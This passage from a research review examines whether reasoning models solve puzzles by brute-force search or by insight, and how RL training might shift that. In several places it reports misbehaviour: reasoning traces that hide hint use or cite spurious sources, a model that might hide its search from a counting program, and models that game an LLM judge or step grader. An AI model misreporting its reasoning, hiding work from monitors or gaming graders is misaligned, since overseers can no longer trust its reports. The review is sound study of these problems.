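Here, 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A random sample of 100 of o3's answers would include only about 13 that the judge had labelled brute force, so it would be better to check 100 answers with each label and weight the results by how common each label is.

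### Missing answers and a single human solution

Empty responses also make the brute-force rate uncertain. The comparison of o3 with the human solutions covers 199 of the 250 mathematics puzzles, with 26 answers labelled brute force. Across all 250, o3's rate would be 10% if it used brute force on none of the 51 missing puzzles and 31% if it used it on all of them. The breakdown by category is missing only about 14 answers, which narrows the range to 12–17%.

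Answers that required long searches may have been more likely to be missing from the results. Han and colleagues list a limit of 10,000 tokens for every model, although they also write that o3 had unlimited time to think and still failed to answer some puzzles. If the limit included hidden reasoning, a long search could have used up all the tokens before the model wrote an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because R1 had the same limit and no mathematics answers are missing from its results. Future studies could avoid the problem by setting a generous limit and reporting empty responses as a separate outcome.

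The human comparison has only one published solution for each puzzle, so it may undercount the shortcuts that models miss. o3 labelled 33 of the 250 mathematics solutions as brute force, but some of those 33 puzzles may have a shortcut that nobody posted. If a model used brute force on one of them, the comparison wouldn't count the missed shortcut. Asking several people to solve each puzzle, and recording their failed attempts, would give a fairer picture of the available methods and of what people do.

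### What a trace can and can't show

The "direct check" in o3's answer to Sandy and Sue could have been a full search, the algebraic method or recall from memory. A reasoning trace might show which it was, but only if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Traces don't always show how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested this by giving models questions with hints about the answers. Models often used a hint without mentioning it in the trace. Similarly, a model that remembers a puzzle's answer could write out a derivation it didn't need. The experiment only tested hints, so it doesn't show how often traces misrepresent a choice between search and insight.

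Written working can also refer to steps the model never took. In the palindrome puzzle, V3 said its wrong answer of 26 was "based on mathematical sources" but named none. Han and colleagues found that o3 also appealed to "standard" results and cited spurious lists of similar problems. Telling it that the puzzle was new and had no literature sharply reduced these claims but didn't eliminate them.

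The presence of a search in a trace is therefore better evidence than its absence. A model that writes out tests of 300 numbers in order did produce those tests, whether or not it needed them, but a model that writes out none may still have ruled out candidates without writing them down. Researchers can check whether a written search matters by deleting it from the trace and asking the model to continue. If the model gives the same answer straight away, it probably didn't find the answer through the search.

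### Counting the candidates

If a model's traces are open, a program can count the candidates it tries without an LLM judge. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did something similar in the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave models four kinds of puzzle and used simulators to check every complete solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. For each solution, they recorded where it came in the trace, whether it was correct and, if not, which move went wrong.

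On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

The results on easy puzzles show why counting all the candidates a model tests can mislead. If a trace reaches the right answer on its third candidate and then tests 40 more, the total is 43, even though the model needed only three tries. The other 40 are wasted effort, unless the model was checking for a second answer. A useful measure should count the candidates up to and including the first correct one separately from those after it.

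The method also depends on candidate solutions being easy to recognise. Shojaee and colleagues told the models to write out the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model that tries two moves, sees a dead end and backs up has also searched, but it leaves no complete solution for the simulator to find. In a critical reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) notes that even with that instruction, models tended to go straight to the final list of moves on large puzzles.

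The approach suits number puzzles better, because a candidate is just a number or a pair of numbers. It requires the model's full trace, because a summary may reduce a hundred checks to one sentence. This rules out OpenAI's o-series, whose full traces aren't available.

### Pairs with and without a shortcut

Another remedy is to compare two versions of a puzzle that differ only in whether a shortcut exists, as the arithmetic benchmark SenseMath does. If a model searches in 90% of attempts when there is no shortcut and 85% when there is one, it is making little use of the shortcut. If it searches in only 10% of attempts when there is one, it usually finds the shortcut.

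Pairs also reduce the harm from a poor judge. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the formula above gives

reported gap = (s − f) × true gap.

False alarms no longer create a gap where none exists. With s at 61% and f at 5%, a true gap of 80 points would appear as 45 points, which is too small but has the correct sign.

The two versions have to match closely. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) pairs 97 well-known puzzles with minimally edited versions that have an obvious answer. Some of the easy versions also have a new story (chameleons that change colour when they meet become sports fans who change teams), which helps to separate reasoning from memory of a famous text. But the edits remove the puzzle's difficulty, whereas a test of brute force should remove only the shortcut and keep the search equally long.

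The puzzle about two squares that differ by 73 can be adapted for this. A solver who starts with B = 0 and checks whether B² + 73 is a square will succeed at B = 36, after 37 checks. Factoring A² − B² gives the answer at once. If the second square becomes a cube, as in

A² − B³ = 772,

that factorisation no longer works. Trying B = 0, 1, 2 and so on leads to 50² − 12³ after 13 checks. A program can generate thousands of puzzles of both types and choose the numbers so that the searches are equally long.

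### Puzzles that grow

The most informative change to a puzzle is to make the brute-force search longer while keeping the insight that solves it the same. If a model searches, it should try more candidates as the puzzle grows, and its accuracy should fall. If it uses the insight, the number of candidates and its accuracy should both stay roughly level.

*The Illusion of Thinking* is the best-known study of puzzles that grow. Its four puzzles are:

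- **Tower of Hanoi:** move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space. The shortest solution has (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take N actors and their N agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
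- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of N blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens for each sample. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that size, reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

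Critics raised two main objections. One was that the models hit their token limit. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models failed at nine disks or fewer, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen now accepts that the failures come well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop, quoting one output that said "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

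Choosing to stop doesn't explain most of the failures at smaller sizes, because a model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves in the lists, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

The other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for four or more people is enough for any number of pairs, but a two-person boat works for at most three pairs and a three-person boat for at most five. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and models scored zero for failing to solve them. They have since dropped those puzzles, though their reply describes them as less suitable for testing planning and doesn't plainly call them unsolvable.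 They point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. They evidently knew the standard method, which is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, and then move the rest on top. But this method is in many textbooks, so the result doesn't show that the models could discover such an idea themselves.

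Small mistakes could explain much of the collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, which take 255 moves each. If it had the same chance of error on every move, its accuracy per move was about 99.33%, because 0.9933^255 is about 0.18. Nine disks take 511 moves, so the same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3%. R1 did collapse at nine disks. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of accumulating errors to explain which puzzles are hard to learn.

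Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random token selection causes the failures. When they made R1 always pick the most likely token, it still collapsed, at eight disks. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes, so this doesn't rule out accumulating errors. A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, however, since Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

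These results don't show whether the models used brute force. When the researchers included the solution method in the prompt, models failed at about the same sizes, so they had trouble carrying out the steps even when they didn't have to find the method. The Hanoi answer also gets exponentially longer as disks are added, whichever method the solver uses, and 10 disks take at least 1,023 moves.

Increasing a puzzle's size also changes several things that affect its difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* treats the length of the solution and the number of available moves as separate causes of difficulty. Lawsen similarly contrasts Hanoi, where each move is easy to work out, with Blocks World, where the number of options grows with the square of the number of blocks. The Blocks World prompt also specified the fewest possible moves. Finding such a solution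 is much harder than finding any valid one, although the simulator accepted both.

A puzzle used to measure brute force should have a known solution, a short answer at every size, and a shortcut that takes about the same amount of work however large the puzzle is. Researchers should also look at correct attempts separately. Models wrote less on the puzzles they couldn't solve, so a trace that stops growing as the puzzles get larger could mean that the model found a shortcut or that it gave up.

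### An experiment on the training claim

These measures could test whether outcome rewards cause brute force. The experiment would start with one open base model that has had no reinforcement learning, and train several copies on the same kind of problem without access to code. The two-squares puzzle works well because its size is easy to change. At 20 tokens a check, the search grows like this:

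| Difference between the squares | Checks needed | Tokens for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 37 | 740 |
| 1,009 | 505 | about 10,000 |
| 10,007 | 5,004 | about 100,000 |

All three differences are prime, so the same factorisation solves each puzzle in a few lines. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, as in R1-Zero's early training, the model could write out the first two searches but not the third. If the base model nearly always factors straight away, the researchers would need a less familiar puzzle, because training can only change how often the model uses methods it already tries. The cog puzzle could test whether a habit carries over, as long as no copy of the model trains on it.

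Before training, the researchers would give the base model the first line of each method and measure how often it finishes correctly. They could then choose three problem sizes: a small one where search is more reliable, a medium one where the methods are equally reliable, and a large one where search hardly ever works. They would train a separate group of copies of the model at each size, rewarding only correct answers.

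Two more groups would train at the small size with a different reward:

- **Shuffled reward:** the program hands out the same rewards but assigns them to attempts at random. This shows what the training process does when rewards have nothing to do with correctness.
- **Search charge:** a correct answer earns the full reward minus a small amount for each candidate tested. This shows what happens when the method matters as well as the answer.

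Everything else would stay the same, including the number of updates, attempts per problem and token limit. Each group would need at least five runs, because chance can tip a run towards one method early on.

At regular checkpoints, every copy would attempt the same new problems at all three sizes, along with matched problems that have no shortcut. A program would count the candidates in each trace before the first correct one and divide that count by the number a full search needs. On the puzzle with 505 checks, a model that tests 480 numbers is clearly searching, while one that tests three is not. The researchers should look at this fraction for each attempt, because an average of 50% could mean that the model goes halfway through the search every time or all the way through it half the time. To check the program, two people would label a sample of traces without knowing which run each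 came from.

The explanations discussed so far make different predictions about how often the copies search when a shortcut exists:

| Explanation | Small puzzles | Medium puzzles | Large puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards favour search in general | Rises | Rises | Rises, or falls more slowly than with other rewards |
| Outcome rewards favour the more reliable method | Rises | No steady change | Falls |
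| Outcome rewards amplify an early lead | Depends on which method leads at the start | The method that is more common at the start grows | Falls if insight sometimes works |
| The habit comes from pretraining | High from the start, with little change | High from the start, with little change | High from the start, with little change |
| Training mainly improves the ability to find shortcuts | Falls | Falls | Falls |

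The medium puzzles are the best test of the early-lead explanation, because both methods are equally reliable on them. The researchers could strengthen the test by first fine-tuning some copies of the model on a few examples of search and others on a few examples of insight. If the explanation is right, the same reward should then push each set of copies further toward the method it was shown.

Comparing the different rewards would distinguish two versions of the claim that training causes brute-force search. If search increases under the correct-answer reward but not under the shuffled one, rewarding correct answers encourages search. If search stays the same under the correct-answer reward but falls when search is penalized, rewarding only the answer leaves an existing habit in place. Han and colleagues' suggestion could mean either.

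A model trained with the search charge might also learn to hide its search by testing numbers in a form the program doesn't detect. Accuracy would help reveal this. If each check has a one in a thousand chance of error, a model that searches should succeed about 96% of the time on the puzzle with 37 checks and 60% on the one with 505. Factoring should work almost equally well on both. A copy that writes down few candidates but whose accuracy still falls this steeply is probably still searching.

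## Can training be changed so that models find the shorter solution?

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR rewards solution hacking, because guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up, and a correct answer found by search gets the same reward as a derived one. If they are right, developers should penalise a bad process during training as well as a wrong answer. Along these lines, researchers have tried giving rare methods more credit, rehearsing neglected ones, showing models short solutions, grading individual steps and penalising length. Small models trained in these ways often solve more problems or keep using a wider range of methods. But in the one experiment here that measured shortcut use, accuracy rose but shortcut use did not, and most of the other methods reward something that only sometimes accompanies insight.

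### Giving common methods less credit

Hu and colleagues published Uniqueness-Aware RL in January 2026. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and an LLM judge, a larger model from the same family, sorts them by strategy. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two attempts that use the quadratic formula count as one strategy even if one shows more working. An attempt that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) counts as another. Training then works as in GRPO, except that it multiplies each attempt's advantage by

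1 / f^α,

where f is the number of attempts that use the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose five attempts find the answer by search, one finds it by an insight, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt starts with an advantage of 0.577. If the wrong attempts used other strategies, the credit changes as follows:

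| | Ordinary GRPO (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search | +0.577 | +0.258 | +0.115 |
| The insight | +0.577 | +0.577 | +0.577 |
| All five searches together | +2.887 | +1.291 | +0.577 |

With α = 1, search and insight get the same total credit, so search no longer benefits from being more common. Insight gets no more credit than before, because the multiplier is never above 1. The method therefore can't do much to reinforce a strategy the model hardly ever tries.

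Wrong attempts count towards f too. With α = 1, a strategy's total credit comes to

(its success rate − the overall success rate) / σ.

If both wrong attempts had been failed insights, insight would have succeeded once in three tries. Insight's total credit would be −0.96, while search would still get +0.58. So the method no longer favours an approach for being common, but it still favours one that is more reliable. On a puzzle with few cases, where search is more reliable, it would still favour search.

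*The Past Is Not Past* (2026) notes that such methods compare attempts only within the current batch, another limitation, which Hu and colleagues also acknowledge. A strategy that turns up once in every set of eight attempts therefore counts as rare each time, however long the model has been using it.

### Does a rare method mean an insight?

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main measure is pass@k. They also summarise it with the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. These are the areas for Qwen2.5-7B with k up to 256:

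| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

The gains are modest. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method recovered only what ordinary training had lost. On Qwen3-8B, it beat the better of two other methods for encouraging exploration by 0.003 to 0.012.

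The area measures how often the model succeeds, but not which methods it uses. Hu and colleagues therefore collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked which of these solutions appeared in 32 attempts by the model. The trained model found more of the human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the original model found two. But the original model had not had any reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the new weighting.

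On a combinatorics problem, coverage rose from one of the four human methods to three. One of the added methods was casework, which is closer to search than to insight. The judge is told only to decide whether strategies are completely distinct, so nothing in its instructions favors insight over search. If five attempts had used the same insight and one had searched, the search attempt would have received five times as much credit as each of the others.

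Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* that rewarding variety led to more search. They trained models to write programs for optimisation problems, such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities. A program could call a general-purpose solver, use an exact algorithm written for the problem, or run a heuristic search, which looks for a good answer without guaranteeing the best. Correct programs earned a bonus for using a strategy that few other correct programs used, or for an unusual running time. Automatic checks compared the declared strategy with the code, so that a model couldn't earn the bonus by mislabelling its strategy.

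For a model with 4 billion parameters, the bonus for rare methods raised average pass@1 from 42.6% to 45.6% and pass@8 from 58.5% to 62.3%, compared with the same training without it. During training, the share of exact algorithms stayed about the same while heuristic search steadily grew. Heuristic search may be sensible for large industrial problems, but this result shows that rewarding rare methods can increase search.

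### When the judge's taste becomes the target

Rewards for variety can also produce solutions that only look different. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by their underlying approach. Its labels matched the human reference labels on 85% of 80 pairs of solutions, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. They then counted how many approaches appeared, on average, in 16 correct solutions to a problem:

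| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Reward for varied meaning (DQO) | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Reward for varied wording (DIVER-TD) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for varied equations (DIVER-ED) | 1.88 | 1.57 |

No method kept as many approaches as the original model had. In the 7B model, all three rewards for variety left fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO did. According to Lee and colleagues, training often increased the variety of wording and notation within a narrower set of approaches.

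They also tried rewarding the model based on an LLM judge's score for how varied its approaches were. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences and didn't broaden its approaches. The same could happen with Uniqueness-Aware RL, which also uses an LLM judge during training. Pass@k depends on correct answers, so Hu and colleagues' gains on it can't come from pleasing the judge, but they don't show that the judge rewarded the right differences in approach.

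### Rehearsing every method the model has found

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and add a memory. The first time the model solves a training problem in a new mode, their method stores that solution. Training then returns to the stored solutions at regular intervals and makes each one more likely, with equal weight. If the store holds one search and one insight, the model practises both equally, even if it has found the search a thousand times and the insight once. The method also averages over the tokens in each solution, so a long search doesn't outweigh a short proof.

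The method is called Re:Max when added to the MaxRL algorithm and Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO. In a test on ModeBench with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max's pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and it used 1.9 times as many modes, with rarely used modes given little weight in the count. Both versions beat eight other training methods on accuracy and diversity, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

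Equal weighting seems to matter for diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of equally, the model lost about 0.6 modes per problem on graph colouring. Across all the domains, the two versions were about equally accurate. On the Python and meal-planning problems, where the original model already gave varied answers, a penalty for drifting from that model kept variety better than replay did.

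The extra solutions were useful when the problem changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model and then removed an option from the problem, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

But replay can keep only what the model has already found, so it can't supply a missing insight. What it keeps also depends on how the program defines a mode. In Countdown, a search and an insight that end in the same calculation count as one mode, and the store keeps whichever came first. To preserve insights in particular, the program would have to distinguish solutions by method as well as by answer. D'Aliberti and colleagues note that having more modes isn't better in itself. The largest model they trained had 3 billion parameters.

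### Blending in an earlier copy

Developers may also be able to recover lost methods after training. Zhou and Li had found that their Countdown model could still finish many routes that it had stopped starting. They took layers 20 to 28 of the model at update 275 and blended their weights with those from update 50, when the model was less accurate but used a wider range of solutions. They compared this with other changes on 100 new problems, with 64 attempts at each:

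| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| More random choice of words | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Blended layers | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half the attempts from the update-50 copy | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Blending raised coverage by about four percentage points, a relative increase of 37%. The success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) also rose, though possibly by chance. Taking half the attempts from the earlier copy recovered more solutions but made a single attempt much less likely to succeed.

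Blending restores some of the model's earlier behavior without selecting for insight, so it may bring back searches as well as shortcuts. The coverage figure doesn't distinguish between them. Zhou and Li tested blending on one 3B model and one kind of puzzle, where a solution takes only a few operations. On longer problems, the model may also have trouble finishing an approach it has started.

### Showing models the shortcut

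A more direct approach is to train on solutions that use shortcuts. Zhuang and colleagues took 500 competition problems and had GPT-5.1 write shortcut solutions to them. They used these, along with longer step-by-step solutions, to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions learned to imitate the solutions. Others used DPO, with the shortcut solution as the preferred response. The test was a separate set of 200 problems, and the table shows the most accurate version of each model:

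| Model and prompt | Shortcut use before | Shortcut use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, encouraged to use shortcuts | 36.5% | 23.5% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt | 5.5% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 37.5% |

Both models became more accurate while using fewer shortcuts. Qwen got only six more of the 200 problems right, which could be chance, but Llama got 32 more right. Qwen's answers also became slightly longer after training, averaging 375 tokens, up from 340.

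Some other versions did use more shortcuts, but apparently not because their training examples contained shortcuts. With the encouraging prompt, Llama's shortcut use rose from 44.5% to 57.5% when it was trained only on shortcut solutions, and to 59.0% when it was trained only on ordinary ones.

Using fewer shortcuts isn't always worse, because these models tend to try shortcuts where none works. GPT-4.1-mini classified only 34% of a similar set of 500 problems as suitable for shortcuts. Qwen may therefore have become more selective, but checking this would require separate figures for suitable and unsuitable problems. The experiment shows that a little extra training can improve accuracy, not that it teaches models to find shortcuts.

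### Training a model to name the key idea first

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced DeepInsight, which trains models to name the main ideas of a proof before writing it. They used a language model to extract the core techniques and a short sketch from about 100,000 existing proofs, which contained an average of 3.6 techniques each. Models then learned in three stages:

1. Write a proof from the problem.
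2. Write a sketch, then the proof.
3. Name the core techniques, then write the sketch and the proof.

Reinforcement learning followed, with R1 as the grader. The quality of the insight and logical validity each counted for 30% of the reward, completeness for 25% and clarity for 15%.

On three sets of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 23.4 after ordinary training on proofs, 27.1 after the three stages, and 36.0 after further reinforcement learning. A model that skipped the first two stages and trained only on the full format scored 21.8, so the improvement depended on those earlier stages. The three stages used nine passes through the data, compared with three for ordinary training, so some of the gain from 23.4 to 27.1 may come from extra practice.

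R1 was also one of the two models that graded the final proofs, so the trained model may have learned to write the kind of proof that R1 scores highly. The other grader, o3-mini, was not used in the reinforcement learning. Comparing R1's scores with the combined ones implies that both graders' scores rose by about a third during that stage. This makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to R1's grading, although both models may favor the same kind of proof.

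Of these methods, this one comes closest to rewarding insight. The proofs improved, but the final scores measure validity, completeness and clarity, which also made up 70% of the reward, so they don't show whether the model got better at identifying key ideas. A core technique can also be a standard theorem, which a model may be able to name from memory without any originality. The test also provides little evidence about brute force, because checking cases can rarely prove a general theorem. Wang and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

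### Grading the steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, describes a process reward model that gives each step a reward of log q, where q is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct.

Whether this favours search depends on how training combines the steps. Suppose a search has 100 steps, each with q = 0.99, and an insight has five steps, each with q = 0.9. Adding up the rewards gives

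- search: 100 × log 0.99 = −1.01
- insight: 5 × log 0.9 = −0.53.

The insight gets a higher total reward because every extra step lowers the total slightly, even if the step is almost certainly correct. If training uses the average reward per step instead, the search scores higher, at −0.01 against −0.11. Neither calculation depends on whether a step contains an idea.

The grader can also be wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B-parameter model on step grades alone. The model earned more than 90% of the maximum reward but got fewer than 4% of answers right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

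### Charging for length

Because a written-out search is usually long, a penalty for length should discourage it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − γL,

where L is the number of tokens and γ sets the size of the penalty. The danger is that a guess is shorter still. This example uses made-up figures for a question with four options:

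| Method | Chance of success | Tokens | Average reward, no penalty | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Insight | 40% | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Guess | 25% | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the smaller penalty, search still gets more reward than insight. The larger penalty reverses this, but it also rewards a blind guess more than a careful search, so the model would learn to guess on questions with no shortcut.

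*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that a length penalty lowered accuracy in a 1B model. During training, the model lost 0.005 of reward per token, whether or not its answer was right. On school mathematics problems, its average answer shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss of accuracy.

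Results were better for a 1.5B model that had learned to imitate R1's long traces. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several rewards, averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correct answer, with a penalty on the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
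| Step grades only | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Correct answer and step grades | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| The same, with an adaptive penalty on steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The best combination cut length by more than half and raised accuracy by four points. This model probably started with a lot of unnecessary text, whereas the 1B model's answers were only a few sentences long to begin with. But token counts don't show whether the model dropped long searches or kept its methods and stopped repeating and rechecking its work.

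### Would these methods work on larger models?

Only Zhang and colleagues changed the training of a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Their 32B model averaged 69.7% on seven sets of optimisation problems, up from 52.4% before training. However, they measured the diversity bonus's effect separately only on the 4B model, so the larger model's gain could come mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning.

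A larger model may find an insight more often, which would give these methods more to reinforce. But its attempts may also be too similar, as GPT-5.6 Sol's were on the graph problems. If its attempts during training were that similar, there would rarely be a second approach for a judge to reward or a memory to store.
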